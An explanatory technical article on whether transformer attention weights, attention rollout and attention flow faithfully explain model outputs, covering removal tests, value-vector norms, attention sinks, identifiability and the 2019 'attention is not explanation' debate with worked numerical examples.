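# Attention weights and attention rollout as explanations: leakage to irrelevant inputs and the loss from first-order scores

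## Attention, attribution scores and how they are tested

A transformer is a neural network that represents text, images or other data as a sequence of vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with content from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Large language models now use it, as do many systems for images and video.

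Each time a transformer runs, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that give the share one position in the sequence draws from another. They are easy to record and look like importance scores, so many people use them to colour the words of a review or the patches of a photograph. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". A recent monograph, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), also interprets the weights as showing which positions are relevant to the model. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), a study of the language model BERT, makes a narrower claim, that a weight governs how "important" one token is for the next representation of another token. This describes one step inside the network, but explaining an output requires a claim about the output itself. Most of the dispute over attention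 as explanation concerns the steps between the two.

### One transformer layer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or patches of an image. It assigns each token a vector (512 numbers in the original transformer) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

A layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector. Roughly, the query stands for the kind of content the token needs and the key for the kind it has to offer. The value vector is the content itself, in the form that other tokens receive when they read this one. To find how strongly token i reads token j, the layer takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of their length, d. The softmax, a function that converts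 any list of scores into positive shares, then gives the attention weight:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Say token i can read three tokens and its scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token's weights sum to 1 whatever the input, which means that one weight can rise only if another falls. The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products:

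z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

What token i receives therefore depends on the value vectors as well as on the weights.

The attention matrix contains all these weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. Every row sums to 1, but a column's sum depends on how much attention its token receives.

Each layer does all this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own learned matrices and so produces its own table of weights. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. It joins their outputs end to end and mixes them with another learned matrix. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables for a single input. An attention weight between two words therefore has to be specified by head and layer, or as an average. A common shortcut is to average over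 heads, which leaves one table per layer.

The layer adds the output of attention to the token's incoming vector, which a path called the residual connection carries past the attention step. A token's own content therefore survives even where its attention weight on itself is close to zero, and the attention matrix does not record this. The feed-forward part comes next and consists of two learned linear maps with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. It works on each token separately, moving nothing between tokens, but it can change a token's vector greatly, and the attention matrix does not show this change either. The feed-forward part has its own residual connection, and the original design rescales the vectors after each addition.

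Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so after the first layer each position holds a mixture of several tokens. An attention weight in the eighth layer is therefore the share of attention from one mixture to another. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to try to trace these mixtures back to the input.

### Encoders, decoders and the [CLS] token

In an encoder, every token can attend to every other token. In a decoder, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly 0. The original transformer used an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation. BERT uses only an encoder, and the GPT models use only a decoder. To continue a text, a decoder predicts the next token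 from the vector at the last position.

A classifier on top of an encoder needs one vector for the whole text. BERT uses the final vector of [CLS], a special token that stands for no word and sits at the start of every input. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, the classifier multiplies this vector by a learned matrix, adds a constant for each class, and applies a softmax to get class probabilities. The other tokens' final vectors do not enter this calculation. BERT's decision depends on the output at [CLS], as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points out, so this vector must contain everything the classifier needs from the entire sequence. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to reduce this dependence by drawing on more layers and tokens.

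To explain such a model, people often use the [CLS] row of an attention matrix, since it already has one number for each token. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, studied a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. It has no [CLS] token, so they summed each column of the matrix instead.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input, or group of inputs, contributed to an output, usually with one score per input. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines this usual kind as a list of d numbers that divides the credit for a single prediction among a model's d inputs. It distinguishes attribution from explanation, a wider category that also includes rules, similar examples and counterfactuals, and from a feature's causal effect, which is how the prediction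 would change if someone intervened on that feature.

Every attribution method also depends on a choice, often unstated, of what it means for an input to be absent and what the actual input should be compared with. Different choices give different scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they put the inputs in the same order. Because explanations can disagree this much, it matters how one tells a better attribution from a worse one.

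Checking whether a heat map makes sense is the wrong way to test an attribution, because it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would trust the prediction for no good reason.

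Checking whether explanations make users more accurate does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these heat maps than without them, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Comparing attributions with human annotations fails for a related reason. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A faithful attribution gives the road some of the credit, so a test that rewards only scores inside a hand-drawn box around the car will mark it down.

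Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

### Removal tests

A removal test deletes, masks or replaces inputs and compares the resulting change in the output with the inputs' attribution scores. Removing a word with a high score should change the output more than removing a word with a low score.

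Petsiuk and colleagues test attribution scores in two ways. Their deletion test removes inputs one at a time, highest score first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A steep early drop is a good sign for the attribution. Their insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the inputs back in the same order, so a steep early rise is the good sign.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 that the review "dull film about trains" is negative. With no words, it assigns 0.50. The word "dull" adds 0.35, "film" adds 0.05, and the other two words add nothing. Attribution A ranks the words in the order "dull", "film", "about", "trains", and attribution B ranks them "about", "trains", "film", "dull".

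| Words removed so far | A removes | Probability | B removes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 1 | dull | 0.55 | about | 0.90 |
| 2 | film | 0.50 | trains | 0.90 |
| 3 | about | 0.50 | film | 0.85 |
| 4 | trains | 0.50 | dull | 0.50 |

The average of the five probabilities, a simple stand-in for the area under the curve, is 0.59 for A and 0.81 for B. Lower is better in a deletion test, so A ranks the words better. In the insertion test, where higher is better, the averages swap to 0.81 for A and 0.59 for B, so A is better again. Research on text often uses two related measures. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the top-ranked words (0.35 for A's first word), and sufficiency measures how well those words preserve the output on their own ("dull" alone keeps the probability at 0.85). Testers can also remove the least relevant inputs first, in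 which case the output should stay steady for as long as possible.

Removing part of an image is difficult because something has to fill the gap. Petsiuk and colleagues list constant grey, blurring and cropping among the options, and warn that each can introduce false evidence. For example, an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. With text, one can delete a word or replace it with a neutral token, but either way the resulting sentence may be unlike any in the model's training data.

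*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can distort a test. Its image classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged images, and the original classifier failed mainly because they looked so different from its training data.

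Hooker and colleagues therefore built retraining into the test. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, trains new models on the altered images and measures their accuracy. A better attribution should produce a sharper fall in accuracy. They acknowledge that the retrained models are no longer the model that the attribution was meant to explain. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels held information about the class, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the original output depended on them.

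Retraining also lets the new model learn from the mask. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a simple task with the classes "object on the left" and "object on the right". A sensible attribution highlights the object, so the test blanks it out. The retrained model can then infer the class from the position of the blank patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution scores poorly. Retraining tests have other weaknesses, including a persistent "blurriness bias" reported in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), but they remain in wide use.

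### Three questions about attention scores

The definition of an attention weight does not guarantee that the weight tracks what the output depends on. A [CLS] row may put 0.4 on a word whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged, and detecting this requires a removal test or a similar test.

In work on how irrelevant inputs receive credit, "leakage" refers to two different things. Multi-hop leakage, Chen and Nordling's term, is weight that attention rollout places on a pair of tokens even though an individual layer had set that pair's attention weight to zero, because paths through other tokens restore the link. Encoding leakage is class information that a retrained model can read from how a score-based mask treats inputs that should not decide the class, as with the blank patch on the left or right. Multi-hop leakage arises when the scores are calculated, whereas detecting encoding leakage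 requires masking inputs by their scores and training a new model, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Rong and colleagues write of "Class Information Leakage" through the mask. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), who also found class information in the order of the scores, prefer the term "encoding" and note that others have used "information leakage" for similar phenomena.

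An attention weight is a score for a pair of tokens, the one attending and the one attended to, while a heat map over a sentence shows first-order scores, one number per word. Drawing the heat map therefore requires reducing a table of weights to a list. In "not good", the negative verdict depends on the interaction between the two words, which separate scores for "not" and "good" cannot express. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) argues that important information disappears when a method folds interactions into a single score per input. Keeping the full table of attention weights does not automatically solve this, since the weight between "not" and "good" is the share of one token's attention that goes to the other and need not measure their joint effect on the output.

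## Reading one layer's attention weights as importance

The simplest way to explain a transformer's output with attention is to display the weights of a single layer as they are. For a BERT classifier, this usually means the [CLS] row of the last layer, since that layer's other rows have no effect on the decision. The row may come from one head or be an average over all twelve. A recent example is *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and offers the model's attention over the sentences of the case as an explanation.

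Reading raw attention weights as importance assumes that the larger a token's attention weight, the more it contributes to the output, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) spell out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Averaging over heads also assumes that every head matters equally. Neither assumption follows from how a layer works, and one head may add a much longer vector to the token than another.

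### The size and direction of value vectors

An attention weight does not reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies. Suppose a token attends to one neighbour with weight 0.9 and another with weight 0.1. If the first neighbour's value vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 5, the first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 0.5. A heat map of the weights would show the first neighbour as nine times as important, but the vector it contributes is less than a fifth as long.

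Kobayashi and colleagues measured this effect in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths of the vectors typically vary by about 22% around their average, far less than in the example above, though in the most variable head they range from 0.96 to 12.66. Weights were most misleading for special tokens and punctuation. Many heads give a very large weight to [SEP], a marker BERT puts at the end of each text segment. Yet [SEP] contributes little, because its vectors are short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], and −0.25 for commas and full stops. It was only −0.06 for all other tokens, so a large weight on an ordinary word does not usually go with a short vector.

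These measurements help explain why, as *What Does BERT Look At?* had found, changing the attention to [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions. That earlier paper suggested that heads attend to [SEP] when there is no useful information to collect.

Value vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel. Take three tokens whose values are single numbers, 4, −4 and 1, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 2, −1.2 and 0.2, and the output is 1. The second token has a larger weight than the third, but it pushes the output the other way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a score that takes this into account:

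c_ij = α_ij · (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, v_j)

Here o_i is the attention output for token i, and v_j is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The scores for one reading token sum to 1, and in the example they are 2, −1.2 and 0.2.

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explains 5.5% of the variance in this contribution. Leaving out the first token of each text raises the figure to 44.9%. For the remaining tokens, weight and size together explain 57.9%, while weight and direction explain 83.4%, so direction matters more than size.

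A token can contribute to one layer's output without contributing to the model's output, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ran removal tests on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention gave the worst ranking. Including vector size improved it, and including direction improved it most. Some methods for combining layers use similar corrections, such as the one in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022).

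### Attention sinks

The first token affects these figures so much because it is usually an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives disproportionate attention but contributes little information about the text or the task.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for attention sinks in ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread equally. Four of the models had strong sinks and let every token attend to all earlier ones. In those four models, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, the sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the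 size of the attention output.

Zhang and colleagues then altered the sinks' keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. This changed accuracy in these four models by at most three percentage points, but it changed the heat maps a great deal. The image token with the most attention never lay on the object in question before the edit, but did in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model. In the Gemma-4 models, by contrast, removing the sinks changed the outputs. Most of these models' layers can read only nearby tokens, and in those layers the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. One therefore cannot tell from the attention weight alone whether a sink matters.

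Even a sink with short value vectors may affect the model's predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, the predictions got steadily worse. These vectors point slightly against those of the other tokens, a pattern that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone think the sink cancels the small contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens.

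This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found. The attention they took away from the image sinks went back to a sink among the text tokens. Its value vectors point in the same direction as those of the image sinks, so the layer's output hardly changed. A large weight on a sink is therefore poor evidence that the token's content matters, but it also doesn't show that the model could work without the token.

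### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. With attention weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), the output is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2. With weights (0, 1, 0), it is also 2. The rest of the model receives only this output, so its final output is the same in both cases, although a heat map of the weights highlights the outer tokens in the first case and the middle token in the second.

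The two sets of weights differ by (0.5, −1, 0.5). These numbers sum to 0, and so do their products with the values. Any multiple of them can be added to the weights without changing the output, as long as no weight becomes negative.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that such alternatives exist for most long inputs. Let n be the number of tokens and d_v the length of a head's value vectors, and let the rows of a matrix T be the value vectors after the head's output matrix. A token with the row of weights a then receives aT from this head. The null space of T contains every list of numbers x for which xT = 0, so adding x to a changes nothing. T has at most d_v independent rows, which leaves at least n − d_v independent directions in the null space. Requiring the new weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of them:

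number of free directions ≥ n − d_v − 1

The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. The example has three tokens and values of length 1, which gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction, the one found above. BERT's heads use value vectors of length 64, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions and an input of 512 leaves at least 447. If one token already has nearly all the weight, there may be little room to move along these directions.

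As a remedy, the same paper proposes effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that lies in the null space:

a_eff = a − (projection of a onto the null space of T)

In BERT, effective attention is identical to raw attention for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as inputs get longer. The middle-layer peak in attention to [SEP] disappears in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths.

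However, effective attention does not recover which tokens a head attended to. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the effective attention (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). The third token gets the highest score even when the weights are (0, 1, 0), which put all the attention on the middle token. Effective attention depends only on the values and the output, so it cannot distinguish between different weights that produce the same output. The scores also sum to 6/7 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient" attention, whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

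Another objection is that the proof counts alternative weights that would give the same output but that the head may be unable to compute from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts only the alternatives that the head's own query-key step could produce. Much of the dispute over attention as explanation is also about which alternative weights should count.

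### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

The dispute began in 2019 with experiments on recurrent networks, mainly bidirectional LSTMs. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions, so its vector for each word also carries information from the surrounding words. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the classifier uses only that average.

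Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested agreement by comparing the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Average correlations across their datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with an LSTM encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from other words into each position's vector, while the heat map assigns the vector's weight to the word at that position.

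In the other test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. For many texts, the distance between the two sets of weights was close to its maximum of 0.69. The clearest exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few telling words determine that prediction, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

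Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a less demanding test by asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, even if those vectors no longer represent particular words. In trained text classifiers, they set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. For example, erasing the first of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Erasing the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset, neither changed the predicted class. This is probably partly because the texts are repetitive, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

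Serrano and Smith then erased weights one after another until the predicted class changed. Erasing them in order of gradient often changed the class sooner than erasing them in order of size. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the size order was. Models with recurrent encoders took the most erasures to change class, models that mixed information only between neighbouring words took fewer, and models with no encoder took the fewest. In models with no encoder, ordering by size worked about as well as ordering by gradient, or better.

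Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A model learns its attention together with its other parts, so its attention weights cannot be replaced freely. An explanation also does not have to be unique, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

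They then looked for alternative attention weights that a model could really produce, by training a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On the IMDb dataset of film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. This supports Jain and Wallace, although on most of the datasets such differences in attention came with larger changes in predictions than their text-by-text search had implied.

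Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the original ones. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights taken from another source. The table gives its F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDb.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
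|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat equal weights on all four datasets and did much better than the adversary's on three. They evidently contain information about which words indicate the class. But like ROAR, the test trains a new model, and weights that help the new model don't necessarily show what the LSTM's own predictions depended on.

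Some later users have read the reply as a general endorsement. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, cites a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an (if not the)" explanation of a model's inner workings. Wiegreffe and Pinter were more guarded. They defended attention as a source of plausible explanations, but wrote that the existence of adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful one. The statute-prediction paper also relies on their argument, but it tests how predictions change when the sentences that received the most attention are removed.

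Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two news classification tasks, so shuffling the weights could hardly have lowered it much. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point to evidence that equal weights make translation substantially worse. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training adversaries failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

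Training can also make the weights matter more. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes ways to tie each position's vector more closely to its own word. With one of them, shuffling the attention weights lowered the SST score by 18.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary model. This is further evidence that mixing weakens the link between a word's weight and its influence.

Bastings and Filippova's main point is that an easier option has been overlooked in the dispute. Methods already exist for telling a developer which inputs mattered to a prediction. One is gradient × input, which takes the dot product of each word's input vector and the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Another deletes each word in turn and records the change in the output. Such methods typically cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step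 in the middle. Convenience is not much of an argument for attention either, since computing gradients takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova do not claim that these methods are always reliable, and they think the role of attention inside a model is well worth studying. But their argument implies that correlating with importance is not enough to justify using attention for this purpose, because it would have to do better than methods that measure importance directly.

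### What carries over to transformers

None of the three 2019 studies tested a transformer, so their figures do not carry over to transformers. In the recurrent models they tested, everything the classifier received had passed through one attention layer. A transformer has many attention layers, with residual connections that bypass each one, so changing one layer's weights may matter less than in an LSTM, and changing every layer's weights may matter more. The mixing explanation still applies because a transformer's layers also mix tokens, and the arguments about value vectors and the null space apply directly.

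Recent work has mostly looked for evidence by intervening on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a move from visualising attention patterns to changing what heads do and observing the effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of several next-token language models. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Prediction hardly changed in GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 3.2 model, and seemed to get worse in a larger Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

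The tokens themselves did matter in some cases. Replacing prepositions harmed OPT-1.3B's predictions more than replacing other words did, and inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions of words 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the content of their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is still limited, since the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters and the Llama results come from only two random seeds each. They also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, but measured its effect on prediction at distances of 40 to 90.

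## Combining attention across layers: rollout and flow

One layer's attention weights describe how that layer mixes its inputs, but above the first layer those inputs are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) addressed this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. In the small model they studied, the attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform, so a heat map of an upper layer highlighted hardly any words. They suggested that the vectors in these layers may all carry similar information, and proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention back to the input tokens.

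*On Identifiability in Transformers* measured how much BERT mixes information across tokens by testing how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token. The position's original token accounted for a median of 30.6% of this response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the original at 30% of positions. Even so, the final vector kept enough information about the original token for a learned linear map to identify it 93% of the time.

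### Attention rollout

Rollout treats an attention weight as the proportion of content that one token takes from another. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix, A.
2. Average A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the results for all L layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1.
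4. Read the row of R that belongs to the position from which the model makes its prediction, such as [CLS].

Every row of every Â sums to 1, so every row of R does too. PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, still implements these same steps. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) applies them to a vision transformer, on the grounds that rollout follows attention through the residual connections of all layers, while last-layer attention leaves out the layers below.

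Averaging the heads assumes that they are equally important, as it does within a single layer. It also assumes that a head can use what any head in the layer below collected, which is realistic because each layer mixes its heads' outputs. So when Abnar and Zuidema examine a single head, they separate it only in its own layer and still combine the heads in the layers below.

The identity matrix represents the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write a layer's output as V + AV = (I + A)V, where V holds the tokens' vectors, and then halve I + A so that its rows sum to 1. This gives attention and the residual connection equal influence. Ferrando and colleagues object to this equal split, citing evidence that attention has a small effect in BERT compared with the residual connection. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, calls the 0.5 a modelling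 choice. The vision model DINOv2, for example, scales the output of attention by learned numbers, so its true proportions differ from one half. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) note in *SkipPLUS* that some methods leave out the 0.5I term.

Multiplying the layers assumes that proportions compound. If token 3 takes half its content from token 2, and token 2 had taken half of its own from token 1, then a quarter of token 3's content comes from token 1. This would be correct if layers only averaged vectors. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that the product omits the value and output matrices, the rescaling of vectors and the feed-forward parts. They say explicitly that they use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a model, not as a faithful attribution of its output. Rollout also has no negative numbers, so when two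 contributions cancel inside the network, it counts both as positive.

Finally, reading one row assumes that the prediction depends only on that position's final vector, which is true of a [CLS] classifier. None of the four steps refers to a class, so if a photograph shows a cat and a dog, rollout produces the same heat map for "cat" as for "dog". PyHealth's function takes a target class as an argument but doesn't use it.

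### What the product contains

With two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

R = (0.5A₂ + 0.5I)(0.5A₁ + 0.5I) = 0.25 (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)

The identity I represents content that stays on the residual connection in both layers. A₁ and A₂ are the attention matrices of layers 1 and 2. A₂A₁ represents attention in both layers, where a token attends to a second token in layer 2 and so receives what the second token had received through attention in layer 1.

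In an example with three tokens, token 2 reads only token 1 in layer 1, while tokens 1 and 3 read only themselves. In layer 2, token 3 reads only token 2, while tokens 1 and 2 read only themselves. The table shows how each term distributes token 3's credit.

| Term | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A₂A₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout (average of the four) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

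Token 3's attention weight on token 1 is zero in both layers, but rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.25, all of it from A₂A₁. Chen and Nordling call this multi-hop leakage, though the credit is false only if none of the information that token 2 passed on from token 1 affected the output.

The exact zeros are an idealisation, since softmax in a real encoder would make them small positive numbers. Replacing each zero with 0.01 and each 1 with 0.98 changes token 3's rollout scores only slightly, to about (0.248, 0.250, 0.502).

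In deeper models, most of the rollout comes from products of several attention matrices. The number of terms doubles with each layer, and every term has the same weight, 1/2^L for L layers. A 12-layer model has 4,096 terms. One is the identity and 12 are single attention matrices, including the last layer's, which people often display on its own. These 13 terms supply 0.3% of each row's total. The other 99.7% comes from products of two or more matrices, although some of the steps in those products are tokens attending to themselves.

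### Rollout in deep models

Each multiplication replaces a row with a weighted average of the rows from the layers below, and these averages tend to be more alike than the original rows. With enough layers, all positions can end up with nearly the same scores. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which takes the two most different rows, adds up the absolute differences between their entries and halves the sum. It is 1 if the two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the three-token example it is 0.75.

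Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 variables, mostly blood tests and similar measurements. The coefficient of the average rollout matrix was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, so the rows of the average matrix are nearly identical in the deepest models. The models were about equally accurate, all explaining 69% to 70% of the variance in age.

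Rola found the same pattern in the largest DINOv2 model he tested, which has 24 layers. The rollout matrix averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022. If the model worked as rollout assumes, every patch of an image would end up with nearly the same vector. But DINOv2's patch vectors can be used to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. Averaging over images makes the rows look more alike than they are for any one image, but this can't account for the result, because Rola's upper bound on the coefficient for single images still averages only 0.065.

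In an extreme case from Rola's paper, two tokens attend only to each other. Both rows of 0.5A + 0.5I are then (0.5, 0.5), so rollout gives the two positions identical scores after a single layer. In a real network, each token would keep its own vector and add a transformed version of the other's. The two sums would usually differ, because the transformation applies only to the vector that arrives through attention.

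One response is to multiply attention matrices from fewer layers. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) combines attention over a selected range of layers and reports that this estimates the relevance of image patches more accurately than either last-layer attention or rollout over all layers.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices Â but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe between a token in one layer and a token in the layer below. An input token's score is the maximum flow to it from the output position, which is the most that can pass through the network without exceeding any pipe's capacity. The flow into each intermediate token must equal the flow out of it.

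In the three-token example, the routes from token 3's output to input tokens 1 and 2 each have two pipes of capacity 0.5, so each route has a maximum flow of 0.5. The route to input token 3 has one pipe of capacity 0.5 and one of capacity 1, and the narrower pipe limits the flow to 0.5. Attention flow therefore gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while rollout gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

The difference arises because attention flow measures the strength of a single path by its smallest weight, while rollout uses the product of its weights. For a path of ten weights of 0.5, the smallest weight is 0.5 and the product is below 0.001. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as passing content on in exact proportion to the weights, and flow as measuring the maximum amount that could have passed through. Flow also tends to spread credit more evenly over the most attended tokens, so its heat maps are less sharp.

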